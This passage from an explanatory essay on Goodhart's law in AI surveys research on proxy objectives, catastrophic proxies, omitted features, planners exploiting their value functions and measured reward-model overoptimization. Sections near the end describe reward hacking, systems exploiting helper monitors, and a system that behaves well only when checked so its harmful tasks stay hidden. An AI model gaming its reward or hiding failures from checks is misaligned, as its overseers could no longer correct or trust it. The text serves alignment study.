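In that example, the proxy mixes the reward for being in a state with the long-run value of being there. Marklund and colleagues measure the error by the share of long-run value in the mix, the "degree of conflation". With the numbers used earlier, being in the queue is worth about 99 points more than being at home, because the concert comes next. If long-run value makes up only 2% of the mix, the queue's reward rises from −1 to about +1, and the system never leaves the queue.

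They also give a geometric explanation. Each behaviour spends some share of its time at home, in the queue and at the concert, and the possible combinations form a triangle. The triangle is very flat because no behaviour can spend much time at the concert. The reward function points in some direction, and the system chooses the behaviour at the corner furthest in that direction. On a flat triangle, a slight change in direction can change which corner is furthest.

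A designer therefore has to compare the error with the differences the system can bring about. Comparing it with the largest number in the reward function can be very misleading.

### Right about almost every outcome

The 2e limit does not apply if U is close to V at most outcomes but not all. Cross and colleagues at Dovetail Research studied this case using a model in which developers can't make U equal to V but can make sure that U passes some test of closeness. They then release the system, and its optimization pressure grows without limit. A proxy counts as catastrophic only if every way of concentrating on high-U outcomes drives V to its lowest possible level.

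In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of outcomes, both functions take values from 0 to 1, and the test limits the share of outcomes on which they disagree. If people rate every outcome below 1, some catastrophic proxy will pass unless the test allows no disagreements. The proof changes only the worst outcome, raising its U to 1. In the railway example, this proxy is right about three settings and gives the crash a perfect score.

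With 20 switches instead of two, there are 1,048,576 settings, so a proxy could be right about more than 99.9999% of them and still lead the system to the worst one.

The test is more useful when many outcomes are perfect. Suppose people rate 10,000 of those settings as perfect, and V takes at least three different values. A catastrophic proxy must then underrate all 10,000 and overrate the worst setting, because otherwise a perfect setting would at least tie for first place. A test that allowed disagreement on at most 10,000 settings, or about 0.95%, would exclude every catastrophic proxy. It could still pass a proxy that gave a crash and a perfect setting the same top score. Cross and colleagues don't count that proxy as catastrophic because some systems would break the tie in favour of the perfect setting, though others would choose the crash.

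The result is more pessimistic when the features of the world vary continuously. Here the developers sample outcomes and require that U and V rarely differ by more than some tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass every such test, however small the tolerance and however rare the exceptions. They build one in three steps:

1. Trim the highest and lowest values of V by at most half the tolerance, so that no outcome scores 1.
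2. Add a thin spike that rises to 1 at the worst outcome, and another that falls to 0 somewhere else, so that U still covers the full range.
3. Narrow the spikes until sampling rarely lands on them.

The tip of the first spike alone now has the highest U, so strong optimization leads there. The error at the tip is 1, the full length of the scale, so the 2e limit allows a loss of any size.

More testing limits how many outcomes a spike could cover, but it can't rule one out. If three million random outcomes show no large error, developers can be about 95% confident that large errors affect fewer than one outcome in a million, but a spike could still be that small. Testing the worst outcome directly would require U to be roughly right there, but U could still spike at a neighboring outcome where V is almost as low.

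A region that sampling rarely reaches doesn't have to be narrow. In a world with ten features, a region that covers a quarter of each feature's range contains only about one outcome in a million. An error there could increase gradually and still go undetected in most tests.

A limit on how fast the error can change would help if outcomes had few features. Suppose the error changes by at most 0.1 when no feature changes by more than 0.01. Developers could then check a grid of outcomes and know the error everywhere to within 0.1. This would take 50 checks with one feature, but about 10¹⁷ with ten.

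### Whether training would produce such a proxy

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they stress that the proof does not show how likely training is to produce one. They say the proxy with the spike is not particularly natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

To calculate the probability of catastrophe, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible proxy. There is some evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, which might make an isolated spike unlikely. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. A programming language with a built-in command for the spiked function would make that function very simple, so one can make the probability as high or as low as one likes by choosing the language. Cross and colleagues conclude that a useful estimate requires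 first finding out what kind of simplicity real training favours.

The spike is also on the worst outcome only because the proof is constructed that way. If a large error fell on a random outcome, the system would on average do no worse than choosing at random, as with independent heavy-tailed errors.

Extremal Goodhart gives a more natural way for U to be right about almost everything and badly wrong about the options it scores highest. Demski and Garrabrant compare regressional Goodhart to interpolation, which estimates values between known points, and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, which extends a pattern beyond them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example involving the length of a chatbot's answers. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, even though extra length stops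 helping at some point.

Suppose the lengths of ordinary answers are normally distributed, with a mean of 500 words and a standard deviation of 100. Each 100 words adds a point of quality (V) up to 1,000 words, and each 100 words after that takes a point away. The reward model's score (U) is one point for every 100 words, so it is wrong only about answers longer than 1,000 words, which are about one in 3.5 million ordinary answers. A system that maximizes U and can write up to 5,000 words would get a U of 50 and a V of −30, when the best possible V is 10.

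This error doesn't need a spike. "Longer is better" is a simpler rule than the truth, so a preference for simple functions would make the mistake more likely. The 2022 study says extremal Goodhart was probably the main reason that quality eventually fell in its experiments. It adds that the problem can also be seen as a reward model failing to take every relevant feature into account.

### The right features at the wrong exchange rates

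An obvious response is to include everything people care about in the system's objective. Cross and colleagues examine proxies that include every valued feature and increase with each one. Such a proxy can differ from V only in its exchange rates, meaning how much of one feature makes up for a loss of another.

Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant with a fixed budget. Its objective depends on the number of meals served and on customer satisfaction, but better ingredients mean fewer meals. The combinations at the edge of what the budget allows form the *Pareto frontier*, where the restaurant can improve one feature only by reducing the other. A system that optimizes any of these proxies ends up on the frontier, but Cross and colleagues prove that for every point on the frontier, including the worst one, there is a proxy that leads to it.

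To see how far the exchange rates have to be wrong, suppose that both features run from 0 to 10, that their squares can add up to at most 100, and that people value them equally. The proxy gives meals too much weight:

| Weight on meals (correct weight is 1) | Meals | Satisfaction | True value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 1.1 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 11.8 |

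A weight that is 10% too high lowers V by about 0.1%. Whatever the shape of the frontier, the loss is at most 1 point, because the error is at most 0.1 × 10. The theorem of Cross and colleagues allows much greater errors, since its proxy only has to increase with each feature. It shows that a complete list of features isn't enough for safety, but it doesn't show that *slightly* wrong exchange rates are dangerous.

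The worst point in this example is the corner with 10 for meals and 0 for satisfaction, where V is 10. A proxy with fixed weights never leads exactly there if it gives satisfaction any weight. To reach the corner, the proxy has to place almost no value on the first bit of satisfaction, but most people care most about a thing when they have very little of it.

How bad the corner is depends on what people value. If satisfaction mattered ten times as much as meals, so that V = 0.1 × meals + satisfaction, the corner would be worth 1 and the best point about 10. But the worst result, a restaurant that serves nobody and satisfies nobody, is not on the frontier, so no proxy of this kind would lead to it. Such a proxy could reach the worst outcome only if the possible outcomes had an unusual shape, in which one outcome is neither better on every feature nor worse on every feature than any other.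 Cross and colleagues call this possible but "not terribly natural".

### Features left out altogether

Leaving a feature out is the extreme case of a wrong exchange rate, since the system would give up all of that feature for the smallest gain elsewhere. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect will often set the others to extreme values, which may be very bad if people care about one of them. He wrote that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want," and compared this to King Midas, who was granted his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold.

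Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this idea into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several features of the world, more of any feature uses up limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of the features. If the system settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible level in that state. If some of an omitted feature were left, the system could cut it slightly and spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy does include. That would raise the proxy's value, so the system wouldn't have finished optimizing.

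Their example is a website that recommends content. People care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The last of these is very hard to measure, so the designers use only the first two. True value is the sum of all four features, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose no feature can go below 0, and the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

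| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy (U) | True value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| The system has used the spare resources | 3.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best point | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Further optimization | 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| Highest U | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, the proxy contains exactly the features that most need improvement. An extra unit of resources adds three times as much true value when spent on revenue or engagement as when spent on diversity or well-being. Past the point where true value peaks, the extra unit would add more in diversity or well-being, but the system keeps moving resources from them to revenue and engagement. El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call this the strong form of Goodhart's law, because further optimization does harm.

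The error also looks small at the start. If every familiar option has about the same amount of diversity and well-being, leaving these out of the system's values hardly affects its choice, because an error shared equally by all the options doesn't change their ranking. The error matters only when the system changes something that used to stay fixed.

The theorem depends on the omitted features competing with the others for resources. A restaurant AI whose objective left out hygiene might still keep the kitchen clean, because food poisoning would reduce the number of meals served. In that case, cutting hygiene frees no resources the system can use. Russell's "often" therefore describes the general case better than the theorem's "every".

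### When the result is worse than the present

A feature at its lowest level isn't necessarily a disaster, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which it becomes one. Roughly, if moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, optimization can push V below any given level. They call this condition *compactness*, and it holds, for instance, in many cases where each feature has diminishing returns. The result also requires that at least one omitted feature can fall low enough.

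The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks this second requirement matters a great deal. In his example there are two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. Neither can go below 0, and resources limit them so that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Suppose the true value V is x + y, where y is beauty, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is just x. V is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. A system that maximizes the proxy instead reduces y to 0, where 2ʸ is 1. That leaves 19 for 2ˣ, so x and V are both about 4.25.

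Whether this is a loss depends on the starting state. True value falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it alone doesn't determine whether optimization will leave people worse off.

In this example, the floor under y prevents a greater loss. If y could fall to −1, V would end at about 3.3, which is lower than at either starting point. If y could fall to −10, V would end at about −5.7. Because x can never exceed 4.33, beyond a certain point the system gives up y for almost no gain in x.

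Neth also thinks compactness excludes too much, because it never holds if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose V is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(x + y)). This V ranks outcomes exactly as x + y does, so the system makes the same mistake as before, but compactness fails because V never falls below 0. The change of scale also makes the mistake look less serious, since the fall from (3, 3) is 29% of the starting value on the first scale and about 1% on the second. Without an agreed scale, people can say that an outcome is worse but not that it is much worse.

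He proposes two replacements for compactness. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best possible outcome keeps at least one omitted feature above its lowest level. Optimizing U then can't lead to a best possible outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if the present world has some omitted feature above its lowest level, and every possible outcome with that feature at its lowest level is worse than the present. Optimizing U then eventually leaves people worse off than they are now.

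| Starting point | V at the start | V at the end | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | Holds | Holds |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | Holds | Fails |

In another of Neth's examples, even Minimal Balance fails. True value is x + 2y, the two features can add up to at most 5, and the proxy is y. Putting everything into y maximizes both the proxy and true value, so leaving x out of the proxy loses no value.

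Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already fairly well-rounded. His example is a university department that judges research by counting publications. A few more papers of slightly lower significance might be an improvement, but no number of worthless papers would make up for losing significance altogether.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Given that optimization reduces every omitted feature to its lowest level, the condition adds only that the lowest level of one of them is worse than the present. The condition is still useful because it gives people a specific question to ask about each feature. The theorem applies only in the long run and doesn't show how soon the decline begins.

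Even where Actual Balance holds, the loss could be tiny. An argument for catastrophe needs the stronger condition that every possible outcome without the omitted feature is *far* below the baseline. Yudkowsky makes essentially this claim about consciousness and boredom. Neth's model shows what would follow if Yudkowsky is right about either one, but not whether he is right.

### Keeping omitted features safe

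Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two ways to avoid the loss. One is to have the system hold every omitted feature at its present level, so that U can match V exactly at every outcome the system is allowed to reach. The other is to update the proxy as the world changes. People would reward the features that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use, and replace the proxy before other features would bring more.

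The second method works only if the system doesn't destroy resources. A system that would wipe out most of the community's well-being for a tiny gain in revenue could do great harm before the first update, and the only guaranteed protection is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two methods leads to the best possible outcome, provided the proxy at each step contains the features with the most and the least to gain.

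Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything. Someone who could measure every feature, and knew how much each one mattered at every moment, would hardly need a proxy. Holding unmeasured features constant is difficult for the same reason. He has more hope for the simpler policy of stopping when things get worse.

### Which small errors are bounded

If V is a sum of separate contributions, the loss from omitting one is at most the difference between the most and the least it could contribute, so omitting a feature whose contribution varies little can cause only a small loss. In the 2ˣ + 2ʸ example, y could contribute anything from 0 to about 4.25, and omitting it led to an outcome about 2.4 below the best possible. The loss can be far greater when a feature affects the value of everything else, as consciousness might if experiences are worth nothing without it.

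| How U differs from V | Most it can cost, compared with the best outcome |
|---|---|
| By at most e at every outcome | 2e |
| Slightly wrong weights on features with a limited range | The sum, over all features, of the error in the weight times the range |
| A missing feature that makes a small, separate contribution | The range of that contribution |
| All features present, but any exchange rates | The fall from the best outcome to the worst point on the Pareto frontier |
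| A missing feature that everything else depends on | Nearly everything |
| Right about almost every sampled outcome, with no limit on the rest | Everything |

The first three kinds of error are bounded no matter how strongly the system optimizes, so premise 3 of the four-premise argument fails for them if the bound is small. The last two can lead to catastrophe, but only if the system can reach the outcomes where the errors are large.

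To know that an error belongs in one of the first three rows, a designer needs to know something about every outcome the system could reach. If the system can invent new technology, the designer may not have thought of all the features those outcomes would change.

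## Whether a search with no motive to exploit still finds the errors

A dangerous error does no harm if the system never reaches it. Whether the system reaches it depends partly on how it searches. Even if neither of two searches is aimed at the error, one can find it far sooner than the other.

### Three searches over one proxy

Suppose a power plant has nine dials, each with settings from 0 to 9, which makes a billion combinations. The plant's output is the sum of the dials, and the proxy, U, measures only output. The true value, V, equals U except when all nine dials are at 9. At that combination, U is 81, but the plant explodes and V is −1,000.

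A program that tries combinations at random needs about 693 million draws for an even chance of hitting the explosive one. If it stops after a million draws and keeps the best, it typically ends up with a combination worth about 77, and the chance of an explosion is 0.1%.

Another program starts from a random combination, turns one dial up a notch at a time, and keeps every change that raises U. On average it blows up the plant after about 40 turns. Like the random program, it has no representation of V and no goal of causing an explosion, but it uses the scores to choose what to try next. Gradient methods and planning algorithms also use scores this way, but are more sophisticated.

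A saboteur who knows about the flaw sets all nine dials to 9 immediately. That saves about 40 turns over the climbing program, which saves hundreds of millions of draws over random sampling. Most of the difference in speed comes from search efficiency and very little from motive.

This result depends on where the error is. Suppose the explosion happens at 3-1-4-1-5-9-2-6-5 instead, where the dials add up to 36. Or suppose U wrongly gives that combination a score of 1,000. Random sampling still needs about 693 million draws, but the other searches behave differently:

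| Where the error is | Climbing program | Agent that knows the flaw and wants only a high U | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dials at 9, where U is 81 | About 40 turns | At once | At once |
| An ordinary combination, where U is 36 | Almost never | Never | At once |
| The same combination, where U is wrongly 1,000 | Almost never | At once | At once |

Fewer than one climb in a thousand passes through the ordinary combination, because the scores don't lead there. When U is wrongly 1,000, the agent has to know the scoring rule to find the error, but it doesn't need to want an explosion. U = 36 is the only case where the agent needs a motive aimed at the gap itself to reach the error quickly.

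*Optimization Amplifies*, an essay on mathematical thinking in AI alignment, includes a puzzle that gives an example of a rare exception. The smallest number above 1 that has only 0s and 1s as digits in every base from 2 to 5 is 82,000. Someone drawing random numbers up to 100,000 would need about 69,000 draws for an even chance of finding it, but would reach it on the 184th try by listing, in order, only the numbers made of 0s and 1s in base 5.

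Nobody knows whether any such number exists for bases 2 to 6. The essay describes a hypothetical scientist who would say there clearly isn't one, because the odds are so small, and a mathematician who would call the problem open. The scientist's answer is good enough for someone who draws numbers at random. It is less reassuring if something terrible depends on the answer and the exception is the target of an efficient search.

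### Whether a planner attacks its own value function

One sceptic asked why the safety of a powerful AI system should have to withstand attack. A public chatbot has to because some users try to make it misbehave. But if a powerful system has a motive to break its own safety properties, its designers have already made a serious mistake, and there is no reason to assume that mistake from the start.

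The most direct answer was that the system's own planning acts as the adversarial search. Many AI agents have a *world model*, which predicts what each action would lead to, and a *value function*, which scores the predicted outcomes. A planner then looks for actions with high scores. If the value function overrates some strange outcome, a good planner is likely to find it. Players of a tabletop game do something similar, with no ill will toward the person who wrote the rules, when they discover that bread, garlic and a healing potion combine into an enormous explosion.

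The sceptic's supporters replied that an agent doesn't have to use its planner to find the highest-scoring plan. It can look for a route to a bar or a way to get food, and reject a plan that seems too extreme. The planner serves whatever goal the agent gives it, and finding an input that the agent's value function overrates is rarely a useful goal.

Their main example was an AI that has learned to value diamonds, but whose concept of a diamond also includes a fake. Suppose real diamonds cost $1,000 and fakes cost $10. With a million dollars, the AI could buy 1,000 diamonds or 100,000 fakes. If it counts both equally, buying the fakes gives a U of 100,000 and a V of zero.

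The sceptic's supporters thought the AI wouldn't think of making fakes, because making them takes different steps from making diamonds. Training rewarded the AI for finding real diamonds, so they expected it to look into mines, jewellers and ways of making synthetic diamonds. It would have no reason to ask how to make something else that it would mistake for a diamond.

The other side thought that any intelligent agent would compare unfamiliar plans and notice which was easier. For example, a person who wants to save lives might decide to freeze people's heads so that someone could later upload their minds to a computer. Concern for others evolved in a world without computers, and uploaded people have no genes, yet the idea still occurs to people. It seems to them a good way to achieve what they already want rather than a trick.

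The two sides agreed that when the Boltzmann optimizer optimizes hard, its value function has to be safe even for the strangest futures. They disagreed about whether a capable AI would work that way. The sceptic's supporters thought such an AI would use a *generator*, a component that has learned to suggest plans like those that worked before. Choosing the best of 10,000 suggestions would then be fairly safe, just as the most face-like of 10,000 computer-generated portraits would probably still show a face.

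How safe this is depends on how rarely the generator produces a plan that the value function badly overrates. If one plan in a billion is badly overrated, a choice among 10,000 will include one about once in 100,000 times. If one in 5,000 is, the choice will include at least one about 86% of the time. Training the generator on successful plans may make badly overrated ones rarer, but developers will also want plans that nobody has tried before, and past success is a weaker guide to those.

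### Caring about diamonds or about the score

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who blogs as TurnTrout, developed the sceptical side of this dispute in a series of essays in 2022. In the first, he and his co-author Garrett Baker imagine a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She can make him care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard.

At first, both versions of the boy behave well. But the boy who cares about ratings gradually learns how his mother judges plans. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve spending time near the teacher. Much later, when this boy is far more intelligent, he finds that writing strange symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees would make his model of his mother return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The boy who cares about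 working hard never looks for such a plan, because it wouldn't involve working hard.

Turner calls the design behind the first boy "grader-optimization". One part of the system proposes plans and another grades them, and the first part's only goal is to get high grades. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He and Baker thought the problem would arise even for simple goals, such as planting flowers, which suggested to them that the design is at fault rather than the complexity of human values.

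In a follow-up essay, Turner describes values as influences on decisions. A liking for candy might consist of thousands of small habits, such as reaching for candy when it is in view, and a person who lost one of them would still like candy. He thinks an AI's values could be imperfect in the same way, because they would guide its search rather than be what it tries to maximize.

Turner adds that an agent able to think about its own thinking would avoid plans designed to fool it. If it wants diamonds, it can predict that searching for misleading plans would leave it with fewer diamonds, so it would work on better ways to make them instead. It might still overrate a plan by accident. Turner says he might choose the wrong research project because of a bad mood, but he doesn't expect to die from the mistake.

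Turner accepts much of the case for fragility. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that if a system ranks whole futures and picks the best, only a very small set of objectives would avoid catastrophe. But he doubted that this describes people and their goals well. Any behaviour maximizes some function, such as one that scores whatever actually happened as 1 and everything else as 0, but such a function doesn't explain the behaviour.

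One reader objected that the boy who cares about working hard could still make a terrible mistake. After reading some popular neuroscience, he might ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hard-working, and die. Turner agreed that this could happen. He claimed that the boy might come across a plan that he overrated but wouldn't be looking for one.

This concession matters for premise 3 of the four-premise argument, because the climbing program in the power plant isn't looking for an overrated combination either. Turner's sketch of an agent, in simplified code that he says leaves a lot out, works much like that program. It starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes at a time, and accepts one if it leads to more predicted diamonds. If its predictions or its concept of a diamond are wrong, some changes may raise the predicted number only because of the error, and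 the agent can keep accepting them while sincerely trying to make diamonds. Its safety depends on which changes it considers and how well it predicts their results.

### Mistaken judgement and mistaken values

Critics also asked how the mother would instil the right value. She might instead raise a boy who values difficult work for its own sake and takes harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. He sincerely wants something slightly different from what she intended, and no part of his mind is trying to fool another part.

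Turner replied that a difference in values isn't the same as a search for errors. If a father likes lattes and his daughter likes mochas, she isn't looking for drinks that he would dislike. He accepted that an AI that valued paperclips while people valued love would choose plans that were bad for people, but he thought that was a different problem from the optimizer's curse.

The distinction is reasonable, but the four-premise argument is about this second problem. Turner gives a good reason for an agent to avoid plans it would reject if it understood them better. This protects people only if the agent would reject the plans they would reject. If the agent values fake diamonds as if they were real, further thought may only confirm that it wants the fakes.

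Further thought could help if the AI treated its idea of a diamond as an imperfect guide to something in the world that it can learn more about, as a collector does when asking an expert about a doubtful stone. It could then discover that the fakes don't count. Arbital's brain-scanning AI couldn't correct itself this way, because a fixed procedure defined its goal.

Critics also objected on practical grounds that planning against a scoring function is useful and that they saw no safe substitute with the same benefits. One of them worried that an AI that considered fewer options would lose to one that considered more. Turner thought the opposite, because an agent that considers every possible plan has to spend effort protecting itself from the most misleading ones, while an agent that ignores most plans can spend that effort on its goals.

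The critic compared this to the position of charitable funders, who read many proposals, some written to mislead them. Funders try to make their evaluations harder to fool rather than concluding that evaluation is hopeless. The comparison is only somewhat reassuring, because funders and applicants are about equally intelligent and a funder can usually refuse to renew a bad grant.

### How training might create a motive

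A system could also pick up errors during training without looking for them. If the network that scores outcomes slightly overrates blue diamonds, the network that chooses actions gets slightly more reinforcement whenever it finds a blue one, so it may learn to favour blueness. If the system later finds a bucket of blue paint, it may start painting diamonds. The sceptic's supporters doubted this because the system had never painted a diamond in training, so training had never reinforced doing so.

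One of their opponents described how a system might come to look for loopholes in general. Suppose it stumbles on a new flaw in its scoring about once every 100 training steps and gets a high score for using it, and people correct the scoring about 50 steps later. The correction makes that trick worthless but doesn't penalize the habit of trying tricks, and the next flaw rewards the habit again. The reply was that habits that reliably produce diamonds earn rewards all the time, so they would gradually crowd out the habit of looking for loopholes.

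Both accounts are plausible, and neither side tested them. The outcome presumably depends on how often exploiting loopholes is rewarded and whether the correction also discourages the behaviour that found them. If the first account is right, a search that starts out neutral could produce a system that looks for flaws on purpose.

### What a motive adds

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), at Google DeepMind, define *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. One of their examples is a student who gets the right answers by copying another student's homework. The student knows this isn't what the teacher wanted, but the definition doesn't require that knowledge, so it also covers the climbing program when it blows up the plant.

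*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers when an AI system is likely to exploit a "helper", another AI model that developers use to train or monitor it. Exploitation is more likely if the system is trained to increase the helper's output, or if it has *situational awareness*, meaning it understands its own circumstances, such as being overseen. It is less likely if the system's goal has little to do with the helper's output. The likelihood also depends on the system's abilities and computing power.

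Training on the helper's output can cause exploitation without any hostile motive. If an overseer's approval raises U, the overseer's mistakes become part of the error in U, and an ordinary search for high U can find them. If approval has no effect on U, only a system that knows about the overseer and has a reason to get past it will look for those mistakes.

Suppose reviewers overlook 1% of harmful plans. They will stop 99% of the harmful plans that a neutral search finds, provided high-scoring plans are no harder to judge than others. A system that can predict their mistakes will submit only the harmful plans they overlook, so they will stop none of them, even though they are as accurate as before.

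A motive also makes a system more persistent. A neutral search can get around a ban, as the AI in Arbital's cocaine example does, but if people correct U so that drugs no longer score well, it will stop suggesting them. A system that still wants the old outcome may try to get around the correction, or wait until people are watching less closely.

Finally, a motive can lead a system to hide the evidence. Suppose a system does something harmful in 1% of its tasks. If it doesn't hide this, checking 300 random tasks will reveal at least one case about 95% of the time. If it recognizes every check and behaves well during it, even 300,000 checks will find nothing. Developers can also create hidden failures by accident, because retraining a system until they see no more problems may select for problems they can't see. But those problems stay hidden only while people keep checking in the same way,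 whereas a system with a motive to hide its failures can adapt when the checks change.

The first two premises of the catastrophe argument, that the system's values are slightly wrong and that it optimizes them hard, don't depend on any of these additions. Premise 3, that hard optimization reaches the large errors, doesn't either if the errors raise U and the search is efficient enough to find them. If the errors are where U is low, the premise does require a motive, since a sincere system would have no reason to go there.

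Premise 4 can hold without a motive when the harm comes too fast to correct. The plant's explosion would be just as bad whoever turned the dials. A motive matters much more if the harm builds up slowly and people can see it. An engineer who noticed that eight of the dials had reached 9 could turn one of them down. The climbing program would turn it up again at the next opportunity, but it wouldn't fake the reading or lock the control room, so the engineer could switch it off.

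## How much optimization it takes, and whether stopping early prevents the harm

Many of the theorems about slightly wrong values describe what happens as optimization pressure grows without limit, but real systems stop somewhere. Stopping early can prevent the harm if people can tell where it begins and stop in time. For example, an engineer who turns down one of the nine dials before they all reach 9 prevents the explosion, even though the proxy is still wrong.

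### Measuring the peak

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured where the harm begins for chatbots. Asking people to rate every answer would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true value, V. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. The smaller models' scores were the proxy, U.

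They optimized U in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and returns the one with the highest U. In reinforcement learning, training gradually changes the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. They measured optimization pressure as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot. For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n, and is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

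With both methods, U kept rising while V rose and then fell. These curves fit the gain in V over the original chatbot:

- best-of-n: V = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: V = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α mostly reflects the early gain and β the later loss. Each curve's peak is where its slope is zero:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α ÷ 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
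| Gain in V at the peak | α² ÷ 4β | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | 2 times the peak distance | 2.7 times the peak distance |

Just past the peak, the chatbot is still better than the original. If best-of-n peaked at 1,000 answers, the formula implies that the chatbot would have to choose among about 50 billion answers before it did worse than the original. The largest search in the experiments covered 60,000.

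Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the peak came later and was higher. For reinforcement learning, α was about the same at every reward model size. If α were 1 and β fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak would move from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20, and the gain at the peak would rise from 1.36 to 1.79. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Making the chatbot larger hardly moved the peak, but the researchers tried only two sizes.

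Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse, so a safe limit for one method may be wrong for the other. Adding a KL penalty to training had the same effect on V as stopping earlier.

The smooth curves are averages over many questions. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer that a small reward model scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a V of 0.48. The highest-scoring answer out of 100 was about a tornado. Its U was 0.90, up from 0.23, but its V was −0.34. The highest-scoring answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a V of 0.55, the highest of all. Someone who looked only at this question couldn't have worked out where to stop.

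Gao and colleagues pointed out that the gold model may itself differ from what people want, and that their experiments left out this second error. They also thought their chatbots were too weak to manipulate the reward model on purpose, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can.

### What later work added

Developers can also train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve, including its peak, fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements of the answers standing in for V.

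But not every flawed proxy produces a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes four possible patterns that Khalaf and colleagues identified for methods that select among answers. V can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Stopping early works well when V rises and then falls. When V falls from the start, any optimization does harm, and when V falls and then recovers, someone who stops as soon as it falls misses the recovery.

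Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of training data. In their model, the true values of different answers are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in V is at most

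σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't raise this limit. If p is 1, that happens at about 7.1 for 600 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000. Collecting 500 times as much data therefore less than doubles the useful K, and it raises the limit on the gain by only 37%.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In searches of up to 8,192 answers, the highest V each proxy reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M. This form explained about 95% to 99% of the variation, though a plain logarithm fit about as well for the smallest proxies.

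The theorem limits how much optimizing a proxy can raise V, but not how much it can lower V. The proxy in its proof scores each answer at its expected true value given the data, so optimizing it too hard wastes effort without lowering V. Optimizing a proxy that systematically overrates some answers could lower V substantially.

Developers can also retrain the reward model as the chatbot changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β × d × ln k to the final V. Each doubling of the number of rounds would then add the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows the decline but brings smaller gains each time.

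### Why value turns downward

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same rise and fall in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent moves around. They drew a true reward at random, then made proxies by mixing it with an unrelated random reward in different proportions. V rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 results. The researchers chose the mixtures, which ranged from nearly correct to almost unrelated to the true reward, so this percentage is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

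They explain the fall with geometry. The possible behaviours form a solid with flat sides, and U and V each point in a direction. Imagine a walker in a walled field who should go as far north as possible but follows a compass that points 60° east of north. In the open, each metre she walks takes her half a metre north. She then follows a wall that runs 50° to the right of her original path. Each metre along the wall takes her 0.64 metres further in the compass's direction, but also 0.34 metres south.

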